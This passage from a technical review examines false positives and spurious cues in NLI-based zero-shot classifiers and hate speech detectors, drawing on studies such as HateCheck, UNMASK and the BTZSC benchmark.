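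A strict reading may have contributed again, because a bakery isn't a restaurant. If that ruled out the correct label, a small boost from "book" could have been enough for "rate a book" to score highest. The MNLI model's other error fits this account. That command began "make me a reservation" and didn't contain "book", and the model chose adding a song to a playlist instead.

Editing one label sentence at a time would separate these causes better than editing the command, because replacing "book" with "reserve" in the command removes the word it shares with both label sentences. Changing the wrong label to "I want to rate a novel" removes the shared word but leaves the label just as wrong, so a sharp fall in its score would show that "book" had raised it. Changing the correct label to "I want to book a bakery" would show how much the word "restaurant" had lowered its score.

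In the last command, "highly rated" could add to the effect, since "rated" is close to "rate". It isn't an exact match, so the rule would have to cover related forms of a word. Changing "highly rated" to "popular" would test this. The command also says "place" and "pub" but not "restaurant", so the correct label is at the same disadvantage as before.

All three models made the same mistake on three of the four texts. This agreement may not mean much, because all three started from the same pretrained BERT and could share a rule learned in pretraining, and an ambiguous text could mislead even unrelated models. Ma and colleagues also chose the examples to illustrate a suspicion, and they don't say what share of all errors looks like this.

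### Comparing an error with its neighbours

Researchers who read errors one by one tend to notice the patterns they already expect. In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) describe an interactive dashboard that makes this reading more systematic by showing each difficult pair next to similar pairs with other labels. They built it for SNLI and a large RoBERTa model trained on that corpus.

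To find difficult pairs for the dashboard, Chan and colleagues saved the model six times during training and recorded how much probability it gave the correct label each time. They selected pairs for which this probability stayed low or fluctuated a lot. The model's internal representations of these pairs also had to be close to those of training pairs with a different label. Many of the hardest pairs in a dataset are mislabelled, so they kept only those on which at least 75% of the annotators agreed.

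The user sees the selected pair with two groups of neighbours, one with the same label and one with different labels, and looks for a feature that could have misled the model. GPT-3 then suggests new pairs of the same kind, which the user labels and corrects. The dashboard estimates how hard each new pair is for the model, so the user can revise those that are too easy.

From their own sessions with the tool, Chan and colleagues describe three categories of spurious features. The sentences below are slightly shortened.

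| Category | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct class | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic relevance | A group walks towards something, most of them with backpacks | They move toward something that requires a backpack | Neutral | Entailment |
| Logical fallacies | A man wearing only red pants does a trick | The man is wearing a black shirt | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Bias | A wrestler jumps off the ring to hit his competitor | Two men are competing in a wrestling match | Neutral | Entailment |
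| Bias | A woman, man, and two children | A family | Neutral | Entailment |

They list faults in the data as a separate category. For example, SNLI pairs the hypothesis "a bird was on rocks" with unrelated premises, and labels one pair a contradiction and another an entailment.

Semantic relevance matters most for classification because it causes the same kind of false positives as judging labels by coherence. The logical error about the shirt would do little harm, because neutral and contradiction both count against a label.

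In the family example, the model was wrong by its dataset's labels because it accepted something likely but not certain, whereas in the restaurant example from Snips, the MNLI model was wrong because it rejected something likely but not certain. A model can't meet both standards with the same rule, so improving it on pairs like the family example could make it worse at classifying commands.

The categories are hypotheses about causes, because Chan and colleagues found them by comparing examples, without editing out the suspected features. For example, they attribute the wrestling error to a stereotype about wrestlers, but the premise contains "his", which already identifies one of the two as a man. Replacing wrestling with a sport that people associate less with men, while keeping "his", would show whether the stereotype plays a part.

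In a small trial, they used pairs from the dashboard to test another RoBERTa model, trained on WaNLI, a dataset meant to make models more robust. It got about 30% right, slightly worse than random guessing among three classes. They don't give the number of pairs, and users had revised the pairs to make them difficult for a similar model, so the figure doesn't show how common these errors are in ordinary text.

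### Finding and editing out patterns automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole sequence, from guessing a rule to testing it with edits. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, with three random seeds each. The main steps are:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI training pairs, without their labels, and proposes patterns that might be spurious. For each one, it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "never" in the hypothesis.
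2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. The software then merges duplicates, runs each pattern on the whole sample, and keeps those that are associated with a class in both of two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening step looks at pairs that have the pattern but belong to a different class. The pattern passes if the model predicts the associated class more often for these pairs than for pairs without the pattern.
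4. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears but the correct class stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone.
5. Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten pair without being told the intended class. If its answer doesn't match, GPT-4o tries again.
6. The software compares the probabilities that the tested model gives the associated class before and after the edit.

The measure in the last step is

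`change = p(class | edited pair) − p(class | original pair)`

A pattern is confirmed if the average change is a statistically significant fall of more than three percentage points. The checker in step 5 is not told the intended class, because a checker that knew it might approve an edit too easily.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical tests and a final ranking reduced them to ten, all of which passed the screening. The edits confirmed the same nine for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa with every seed. The table lists seven of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the class when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it's absent.

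| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Share of the class with the pattern | Average change, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Overlap above 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words above 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
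| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

The patterns with the largest effects all concern word overlap and entailment, in line with the results on HANS. The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a pattern that is strong in the data but that the models don't use. Their evidence for this is weak. They had only 27 usable edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and the average change was slightly larger than for two of the patterns they confirmed. They calculated that a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured.

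#### Which pairs they edited

Ravuru and Srivastava edited only pairs whose correct class was the one associated with the pattern. For word overlap, they rewrote true entailments so that the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words, and the models became less confident in the right answer. This is evidence that overlap helps the models accept true entailments. In a false positive, by contrast, overlap makes a model accept a hypothesis that doesn't follow from the premise.

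The screening step covers that case, since it compares predictions on pairs where the pattern points to the wrong class. But it makes no edits, so it can't rule out that the model wrongly predicts entailment on high-overlap pairs for some other reason, such as a shared topic. A more direct test would be to take non-entailed pairs that the model wrongly accepted, reduce the overlap, and check whether the predicted probability of entailment falls.

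Rewriting also makes an entailment harder to recognise. "A man is slicing tomatoes" obviously entails "A man is slicing tomatoes at this moment", but a version with few shared words requires knowledge of synonyms, so even a model with no overlap rule could lose confidence. A control edit that rewords the pair to the same extent but keeps the overlap would show how much of the 11 to 15 points comes from overlap.

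#### Edits that change more than the pattern

A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 had clearly kept the correct class and five were borderline. Some of the borderline edits had softened the sentence, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". This weakens a contradiction, so it is correct for a model to lower its probability of contradiction.

If 10% of the edits changed the correct class and the model rightly lowered its probability by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points without any spurious rule, which is close to the 7.9 points measured for negation. This calculation is pessimistic because the five edits were borderline and few of them would justify such a large drop. Ambiguous edits are also unlikely to explain all of the larger effects of overlap.

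Many pairs contain several of the patterns, and GPT-4o removed them together, so the change measured for one pattern can include the effects of others. Ravuru and Srivastava describe this change as an upper limit on what that pattern contributes.

The opposite error is also possible. In the worked example, the original hypothesis states that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version has the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style is unknown. The code counts the negation as removed because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If the model treats both as signs of contradiction, the edit leaves much of the cue in place and the test underestimates its effect.

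#### Which patterns count as spurious

A fall in probability after an edit shows that the model depended on something the edit removed, but that dependence may not be a mistake. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on a BERT model trained to detect toxic comments. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect among the ten patterns for that model, but insults are often part of what makes a comment toxic.

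They got the opposite result for film reviews. Words like "excellent" and "terrible" were closely associated with the correct class, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions, and they confirmed none of the 13 patterns they tested on two datasets. They explain that such words express the sentiment itself and so aren't spurious. This doesn't quite explain the result, because a model should depend on the words that express the sentiment. A simpler explanation is that the edited review had to keep its sentiment, so its other words were still enough for the model to predict it.

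The method can also find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect. It is hard to write a true-or-false check on words for a tendency to accept any hypothesis on the same topic, like the one Chan and colleagues call semantic relevance. If a model relied on topic, the method might attribute the effect to word overlap, because sentences on the same topic tend to share words.

#### From sentence pairs to labels

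The patterns need care when applied to label sentences, because the template's words alone can produce a match. A long article that contains "this", "is" and "about" shares more than two words with "This text is about politics", whatever its topic. If the model responded to such matches, every label in the template would get the same boost. Like the template bias described earlier, this would matter only when the classifier may assign several labels.

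Ravuru and Srivastava also used their ordinary MNLI models as zero-shot classifiers, scoring each label by its three-way probability of entailment. Both BERT and RoBERTa averaged 81.2% on film reviews. On AG News, BERT averaged 66.8% and RoBERTa 57.6%, although the edits had confirmed fewer spurious patterns for RoBERTa. The three patterns that affected only BERT all concern contradiction, so they may have little influence on which label gets the highest entailment score. Two kinds of model are too few to show how much the confirmed patterns matter for classification, but the number of patterns a model depends on is not enough to predict how well it sorts news.

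## False positives in hate speech detection

Hate speech detection is a good place to look for keyword rules, because many harmless texts contain hostile words. People swear out of frustration, and they quote abuse to complain about it. A classifier that labels every text with a hostile word as hate speech would catch most hateful texts but also mislabel many harmless ones.

### A test set sorted by function

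In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering. A tester specifies what a program should output for a certain kind of input and checks whether it does, without looking at how the program works. To choose which kinds of text to include, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote someone to criticise them.

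The result is a set of 3,728 short texts that test 29 functions. Eighteen functions cover forms of hate, such as threats or hate phrased as a question. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants". Most texts come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed with the intended label.

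HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Insulting a stranger or a profession doesn't count, however nasty the insult. By this definition, 2,563 of the texts are hateful and 1,165 are not.

### An NLI model on HateCheck

Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, tested *bart-large-mnli*, the pipeline's original default model, on HateCheck. They compared nearly 30 wordings of the hypothesis that a text is hateful. "That contains hate speech" had the highest accuracy, 79.4%, while "That is hateful" and "That example is hate speech" each reached only 66.6%, less than the 68.8% that would come from labelling every text as hateful. The average across all the wordings was 75.1%, which is a better guide to what a user without labelled data can expect, because Goldzycher and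 Schneider chose the best wording on the test set itself.

The best hypothesis produced about 670 false positives and 98 misses, calculated from the accuracy on each function and its number of texts. The model therefore labelled 58% of the harmless texts as hate speech and missed only 4% of the hateful ones. The table compares its accuracy on the harmless texts with that of Perspective, a commercial moderation model from Google Jigsaw, which Röttger and colleagues tested in December 2020.

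| Harmless texts | Number | Perspective | NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncements that quote hate | 173 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Denouncements that refer to hate without quoting it | 141 | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Negated hostile statements | 133 | 3.8% | 33.1% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | 30 | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 98.0% | 43.0% |
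| Abuse of individuals | 65 | 84.6% | 7.7% |
| Abuse of unprotected groups | 62 | 62.9% | 11.3% |
| Abuse of objects | 65 | 95.4% | 63.1% |
| Neutral statements about protected groups | 126 | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| Positive statements about protected groups | 189 | 54.0% | 97.4% |

The NLI model and Perspective both do badly on denouncements, negation and reclaimed slurs, so these errors aren't unique to NLI. The NLI model does much worse than Perspective on swearing and on abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group.

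Some of the 670 false positives may come from the scoring formula. Goldzycher and Schneider used the two-way score, which leaves out the neutral logit, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as hate speech. They don't report how many errors would remain if the neutral logit were included. But the formula alone can't explain the pattern, because the model correctly rejected 97% of the neutral and positive statements about protected groups.

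### Four types of error

Goldzycher and Schneider designed remedies for four types of error, three of which are false positives. The most varied type is abuse or swearing that isn't aimed at a protected group. A mild example from HateCheck is "I really can't stand cauliflower."

Counterspeech is another source of false positives. It opposes hate by quoting or referring to it, as in "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." The model labelled all 314 counterspeech examples as hate speech. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of a group use for themselves in a friendly or proud way, for instance to boast about being the best-dressed person in the room.

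The fourth type, implicit hate, can cause the model to miss hateful texts. For example, a remark that members of some group belong in a zoo is hateful but contains no openly hostile word. The model still recognised 89.3% of such texts, so these misses were a much smaller problem than the false positives.

Counterspeech depends on the difference between asserting a claim and mentioning it. Someone who says "The landlord denies that the flat is damp" mentions the claim that the flat is damp without asserting it. Similarly, someone who objects to calling immigrants disgusting mentions an insult to reject it. A model that only detects the words "immigrants" and "disgusting" can't distinguish this objection from the insult itself. BERT made a similar mistake on HANS when it predicted that a premise entailed "The artist slept" because the premise contained "If the artist slept".

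The wording of the hypothesis may contribute to these false positives. "That contains hate speech" is literally true of a text that quotes hate speech, so "entailment" is a defensible answer for the 173 denouncements with quotations. That answer is harder to defend for the 141 denouncements without a quotation. HateCheck's label depends on what the writer asserts, which a hypothesis such as "The writer of this text hates immigrants" would match more closely. Goldzycher and Schneider report accuracy by function only for their best hypothesis, so it is unclear whether a hypothesis with "is" instead of "contains" handles quotations better.

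### Combining several hypotheses

The remedies, which Goldzycher and Schneider call strategies, need no further training. The model tests the text against several extra hypotheses, and a fixed rule combines the results. In the table, "main" means the model predicts that the text entails "That contains hate speech".

| Strategy | Extra hypotheses | The text counts as hate speech if |
|---|---|---|
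| Filtering by target | "This text is about women", and one for each of the other six groups | main AND at least one group hypothesis |
| Filtering counterspeech | "This text supports X", where X replaces the quotation | main for the quotation AND the surrounding text supports X |
| Filtering reclaimed slurs | "This text is about myself" | main AND NOT about myself |
| Catching dehumanising comparisons | The group hypotheses, "This text has a negative sentiment", and five about insects, apes, primates, rats or a plague | main OR (a group AND negative sentiment AND at least one of the five) |

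The counterspeech filter applies only to texts with quotation marks. Here is how it would treat the sentence *The phrase "immigrants ruin everything" has no place in our club*. The sentence and the scores are invented.

| Step | Premise | Hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | The whole sentence | That contains hate speech | 0.94 |
| Judge the quotation | immigrants ruin everything | That contains hate speech | 0.97 |
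| Judge the writer's attitude | The phrase X has no place in our club | This text supports X | 0.03 |

Without the filter, the score of 0.94 is above the threshold of 0.5, so the sentence is a false positive. With the filter, both later scores must reach 0.5. The quotation scores 0.97, but the writer's support for it scores only 0.03, so the final label is "not hate speech". If the sentence had instead ended in "is exactly right", the support score should be high and the label would be "hate speech".

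The next table shows what each strategy changed, with the numbers of texts again calculated from the accuracies by function. Goldzycher and Schneider had designed the strategies around HateCheck's errors, so they also tested them on ETHOS, a set of 997 comments from YouTube and Reddit. For ETHOS, they replaced the groups in the target filter with characteristics such as religion and gender.

| Strategy | False positives removed | Change in hateful texts found | HateCheck accuracy, in points | ETHOS accuracy, in points |
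|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 206 | −82 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Counterspeech | 173 | 0 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 59 | −33 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Dehumanising comparisons | 0 | +8 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| All four | 392 | −106 | +7.9 | +10.0 |

Using all four strategies together raised accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on HateCheck and from 69.6% to 79.6% on ETHOS. On HateCheck, precision rose from about 79% to 89% and recall fell from 96% to 92%. Of the 278 remaining false positives, 211 were negated statements or denouncements without a quotation, which no strategy specifically targeted.

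The extra hypotheses led the filters to discard some true positives. Half of the 82 that the target filter discarded had spaces between letters or used numbers in place of letters, so the model probably didn't recognise the group's name. Another 21 contained a slur, which identifies the group without its ordinary name. The reclaimed-slur filter wrongly discarded some threats and implicit insults, probably because they were in the first person, such as "I'd rather die than date" someone from a given group.

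The extra hypotheses also produce false positives. The model was right 75% of the time when it accepted "This text is about black people" and 90% of the time when it accepted "That example is about black people". If the model wrongly accepts even one group hypothesis, a text falsely flagged as hate speech passes the target filter.

The counterspeech filter scored 100%, but so would a model that always answered "doesn't support X", because the writer rejects the quotation in every HateCheck text of this kind. The 173 texts also probably come from only about 25 different sentences, because HateCheck builds them from templates. With the similar hypothesis "That example is for X", the model got the writer's attitude wrong every time.

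### How well a hostile-word rule fits

The errors on swearing, abuse and counterspeech fit the rule "a hostile word means hate speech", but other results don't. The model was right on 63% of the texts that abuse objects and only 8% of those that abuse individuals, although both use hostile language. It correctly classified most texts with harmless words that look like slurs as not hateful. It also recognised most implicit hate, which often contains no hostile word.

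Goldzycher and Schneider found stronger evidence in a follow-up experiment. Their counterspeech filter would overlook hate outside the quotation marks, so they also tested the surrounding text against "That contains hate speech". Accuracy on denouncements with quotations fell from 100% back to zero. The filter had already cleared all 173 quotations, so the model must have labelled the surrounding text as hate speech every time, even though a placeholder had replaced the insult.

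The quoted words therefore can't be the only cause of these errors. Goldzycher and Schneider suspect that the model mistakes the strong negative emotion of counterspeech for hate. The model could also be responding to the topic, because a complaint about hateful remarks is closely related to a hypothesis about hate speech. A rule such as "strong negativity towards people means hate speech" would fit more of the results than a list of hostile words, but the topic could also explain the counterspeech errors.

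HateCheck can't show which of these explanations is right, because its functional tests show which texts a model gets wrong but not which words or mechanism caused the errors. Röttger and colleagues say that the tests give only indirect insight into the source of a weakness. Identifying the cue would take word-level edits, like replacing "zero" with "one" in the Snips command. For example, if replacing "hurtful" with "untrue" in a denouncement made the score fall sharply, that would point to emotional wording rather than the topic.

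According to Röttger and colleagues, passing a HateCheck test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The false positive rate on HateCheck also can't be assumed to hold for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose harmless texts that are hard to classify.

### Real comments and other languages

The ETHOS results show that false positives were a substantial problem in real comments too. The target and reclaimed-slur filters can only change a prediction from "hate speech" to "not hate speech", so they raise accuracy only if they remove more false positives than true positives. Together they raised it by 10.1 points, or about 101 comments. The model made about 303 errors without them, so at least a third of those errors were false positives. The counterspeech filter, the most successful one on HateCheck, had no effect on accuracy on ETHOS.

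*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023) tested the three filters in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. It used a smaller multilingual model, trained on MNLI and translations of it, and compared results on real tweets with those on translated and adapted versions of HateCheck. The filters clearly improved macro F1 on the HateCheck versions for the model with only NLI training, but mostly lowered it on the tweets.

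Removing only false positives can't lower macro F1, so wherever the score fell, the filters must have discarded some true positives. Goldzycher and colleagues suggest that the smaller model was less accurate on the extra hypotheses. The filters may also fit HateCheck's short, tidy sentences better than tweets, where the target is often clear only from the context. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalent, so the reclaimed-slur filter had no matching test.

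### Sensitivity to the hypothesis

*An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues, 2023) tested 111 hypotheses with three models on four datasets: HateCheck and collections from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. Small changes in wording had large effects. The table gives macro F1 for one model, *flan-t5-large*, on the Facebook comments.

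| Hypothesis | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| This text contains hateful content | 71.8% |
| It contains hateful content | 65.8% |
| This text contains xenophobic content | 66.8% |
| This text is xenophobic | 55.8% |
| It contains xenophobic content | 53.0% |

Hypotheses that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others with the same model, but their ranking carried over less well to other models. Yuzbashyan and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a new hypothesis when the model changes, which requires labelled texts.

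They also divided the Facebook comments by topic and tested only hypotheses that named a type or target of hate. For comments about migrants, the best hypothesis with flan-t5 was "This text is misandric" (expresses hatred of men), which scored 75.1%, compared with 61.6% for "This text is hostile to migrants". Few of these comments can have expressed hatred of men, so the model was probably responding to hostility in general. If the same hypothesis had been used to detect misandry, it would have produced many false positives.

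Part of the success of the "misandric" hypothesis may come from the threshold. "Misandric" is a rare word and could have lower entailment scores than "hostile", in which case only the most hostile comments would have reached 0.5. Macro F1 doesn't show whether a hypothesis gained by avoiding false positives or by finding more hate speech. Comparing the hypotheses at thresholds reached by the same number of comments would remove the threshold's effect.

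### Current language models

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four current language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models received a written instruction instead of an NLI hypothesis, and their balanced accuracy was between 95.3% and 96.6%. The 2022 NLI model's balanced accuracy, calculated from its accuracies by function, was about 69% with its best single hypothesis and 84% with all four strategies.

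Quotations still cause some false positives. MiniMax labelled 27 of the 173 denouncements with quotations as hate speech. In its explanations, it identified the insult as a quotation but still counted it as hateful. If these explanations reflect how the model reached its answers, it distinguished mentioning an insult from asserting one but applied a stricter standard than HateCheck's. However, Wang and Song caution that such explanations often differ from a model's internal computation.

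Reclaimed slurs also remain difficult for some models and complicate comparisons between groups. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless texts about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group's name, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people fell to 3.6 points.

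All four models made the same mistake on 26 texts, nearly ten times the number expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." The models seem to use a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. The NLI model's errors on similar texts could partly have the same cause, because "That contains hate speech" doesn't specify a definition.

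A written instruction can include a definition of hate speech, but this doesn't reliably reduce false positives. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three smaller language models with definitions that varied in detail. More detailed definitions mainly reduced false positives in some cases and false negatives in others, and the effect wasn't consistent across models.

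## Results in benchmarks and applied studies

Benchmarks that pool many existing datasets are closer than HateCheck to the ordinary reviews, news items and comments that a classifier has to sort. Most of their published results are averages, though, so readers have to do some arithmetic to find out whether a low average comes from false positives.

### NLI models against newer kinds of classifier

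*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 models on 22 English datasets with between 2 and 77 labels each. Every model gets the same label sentence for each class, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". Each text has exactly one correct label, and the model must choose one.

The comparison includes embedding models, rerankers and language models, as well as NLI models and untuned encoders like BERT. Embedding models turn the text and each label sentence into separate vectors and choose the label whose vector points in the direction most similar to the text's (the highest cosine similarity). Rerankers, which come from search engines, score how well a document fits a query. Here the text is the query and the label sentences are the documents. Language models get a multiple-choice question that lists all the label sentences, and the letter with the highest probability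 is taken as their answer.

The table gives macro F1 for six of the models, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Model | Kind | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | Untuned | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| bart-large-mnli | NLI | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | NLI | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
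| gte-large-en-v1.5 | Embedding | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Language model | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The best NLI model scores 12 points below the best reranker, which has about 26 times as many parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the differences in score, since gte-large-en-v1.5 is only somewhat larger than the NLI model and scores slightly higher. Aarab left out language models above 12 billion parameters, so the table gives little evidence about the largest ones.

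On sentiment, the best NLI model nearly matches the reranker. It falls furthest behind Mistral-Nemo in the "topic" column, which is misleadingly named because only four of its eleven datasets are about subjects like sport or politics. Six are about harmful content, such as insults and threats, and the other is about whether a summary is factually consistent with an article. Mistral-Nemo averages 0.53 to the NLI model's 0.36 on the four subject datasets, and 0.85 to 0.62 on the six harmful-content datasets.

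### Training on several NLI datasets

Nine of the eleven NLI models are Aarab's own, trained on a mixture of MNLI, a version of FEVER and three newer datasets, two of which were designed to make the task harder or the models more robust. Aarab reports that such models score 6 points higher on average than older ones like bart-large-mnli.

A plain average of the published scores gives a somewhat smaller gain of 4.6 points, but the gain varies widely by type of label. The mixed models, which were trained on more varied NLI data, score 9 points higher on topics and 2 points higher on sentiment, about the same on intents, and 5 points lower on emotions.

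The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because most of the new models start from a different pretrained model. DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT are both newer than BART and might have scored higher even if trained only on MNLI. But BERT is older than BART, and the large BERT trained on the mixture still scores 0.53 against BART's 0.51, which suggests that the data helped. Training the same pretrained model once on MNLI and once on the mixture would measure how much.

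Aarab trained some models with neutral and contradiction merged and others, marked "triplet", with three classes. For the three-class models, the score sets entailment against both alternatives:

`score = E − log(exp(N) + exp(C))`

This score includes the neutral logit, which the common software leaves out. The choice between two and three classes made little difference to the overall averages. On Yahoo topics, however, the large DeBERTa scored 0.53 with two classes and 0.28 with three, using the same pretrained model and data. Aarab averaged the training results over three random seeds, so a single unlucky run is less likely to explain this gap than it would be with one downloaded model.

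### Finding false positives in the averages

Besides F1, Aarab publishes accuracy, macro recall and macro precision for every dataset, but no confusion matrices or class sizes. For a dataset with two classes, these averages still contain a clue. Let p be the share of texts in the rarer class, and let r and c be the recall on the rarer and the more common class:

`accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × c`

`macro recall = (r + c) / 2`

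`accuracy − macro recall = (p − 0.5) × (r − c)`

Since p is below 0.5, an accuracy below the macro recall means that r is higher than c. The model then mislabels a larger share of the common class than of the rare class. If the rare class is the harmful one, the main problem is false positives.

All eleven NLI models show this pattern on a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for threats. On this set, bart-large-mnli has an accuracy of 0.08 and a macro recall of 0.52. A model can get both scores only if it correctly classifies nearly every comment in the rare class and almost none in the common one. Threats are rare among Wikipedia comments, and the scores are consistent with threats making up about 4% of the set. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on that share.

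| Model | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro precision | Harmless comments labelled as threats | "Threat" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bart-large-mnli | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 96% | 4% |
| deberta-v3-large-nli | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 66% | 6% |
| deberta-v3-large-nli-triplet | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 45% | 9% |
| bert-large-uncased-nli | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 26% | 14% |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct (embedding) | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 95% | 4% |
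| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 23% | 15% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 4% | 50% |

BART's macro precision of 0.52 is the average of about 4% for "threat" and nearly 100% for the other label, which BART hardly ever assigned. Aarab finds no general trade-off between precision and recall in any family of models, and describes the rerankers' precision on toxic content as acceptable. That description is hard to accept for threats, because about five in six of the best reranker's threat flags would be false.

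BART labelled nearly all the Wikipedia comments as threats, an error rate of 96%. Most of these comments are about edits and sources and contain no violent words, so a keyword rule can't explain the errors. The cause is more likely in the label sentences. The sentence for "threat" may score higher than its alternative on almost any text, which would be a label bias like the one suspected for "great" and "terrible".

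Negation is one possible cause of these errors. A label sentence for the harmless class may well need a word like "not", which is associated with contradiction in NLI training data, so an NLI model could score the sentence too low. But e5-mistral-7b-instruct made nearly the same errors, and its listed training data include no NLI dataset, so the wording of the two label sentences may be unsuitable for several kinds of model. Scoring both sentences against unrelated texts, as suggested earlier for "great" and "terrible", would settle this too.

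The same pattern appears in a set of social media posts labelled for sexism, where BART's accuracy is 0.08 and its macro recall is 0.51. These two datasets strongly affect the overall ranking. If BART had matched Mistral-Nemo on them, its average over all 22 datasets would have risen from 0.51 to about 0.58, closing more than 40% of the gap between the two models.

The published averages for insults don't show whether BART's errors were false positives or missed insults, because swapping the names of the two classes would leave every figure unchanged. BART's accuracy of 0.42 and macro recall of 0.52 mean that it assigned nearly every comment to the smaller class, which has about 40% of the comments. These errors are false positives if insults are the smaller class, and missed insults otherwise.

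Mistral-Nemo had a low rate of false alarms on threats, but it did less well on toxicity more broadly. Aarab repeated the evaluation on eight datasets from MTEB, an older benchmark for embedding models. On MTEB's dataset of toxic online conversations, Mistral-Nemo's macro F1 was only 0.49, compared with 0.73 for deberta-v3-large-nli.

With more than two labels, each error is a false positive for one label and a miss for another, and the main concern is whether the false positives are concentrated in a few labels. BART's results on Yahoo topics suggest that they are. Its macro recall is 0.28 and its macro precision is 0.53. Such a gap arises when a model rarely assigns some labels but is mostly right when it does, and wrongly assigns a few other labels to many texts. A confusion matrix would identify the overused labels.

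### Why untuned BERT fails in one study and succeeds in another

In Aarab's benchmark, BERT without NLI training scored 26% on AG News, where guessing would score about 25%, and 13% on Yahoo topics. Ma and colleagues' untuned BERT scored above 70% on AG News and above 50% on Yahoo topics.

The two studies used different parts of BERT. Aarab computed one vector for the text and another for each label sentence, then compared them by cosine similarity. BERT's pretraining included no such comparison, so the vectors of a sports article and the word "sports" have no reason to be close. Ma and colleagues used the next-sentence output, which pretraining had already trained to compare two passages. The other two untuned encoders in the benchmark, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, have no next-sentence output.

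Aarab concludes that a model needs explicit training in matching texts to descriptions. Both sets of results fit this conclusion if next sentence prediction counts as such training. The good scores of rerankers trained to judge relevance are evidence that the training need not be NLI.

### Does a better inference model classify better?

Aarab also tested the models on five NLI datasets, measuring how often an entailed pair scores higher than a pair that isn't entailed. Among the NLI models, classification performance rose almost linearly with performance on this test. The relation was also positive for language models and rerankers. Embedding models had similar NLI scores but very different classification scores, so their NLI scores predicted little about how well they classified.

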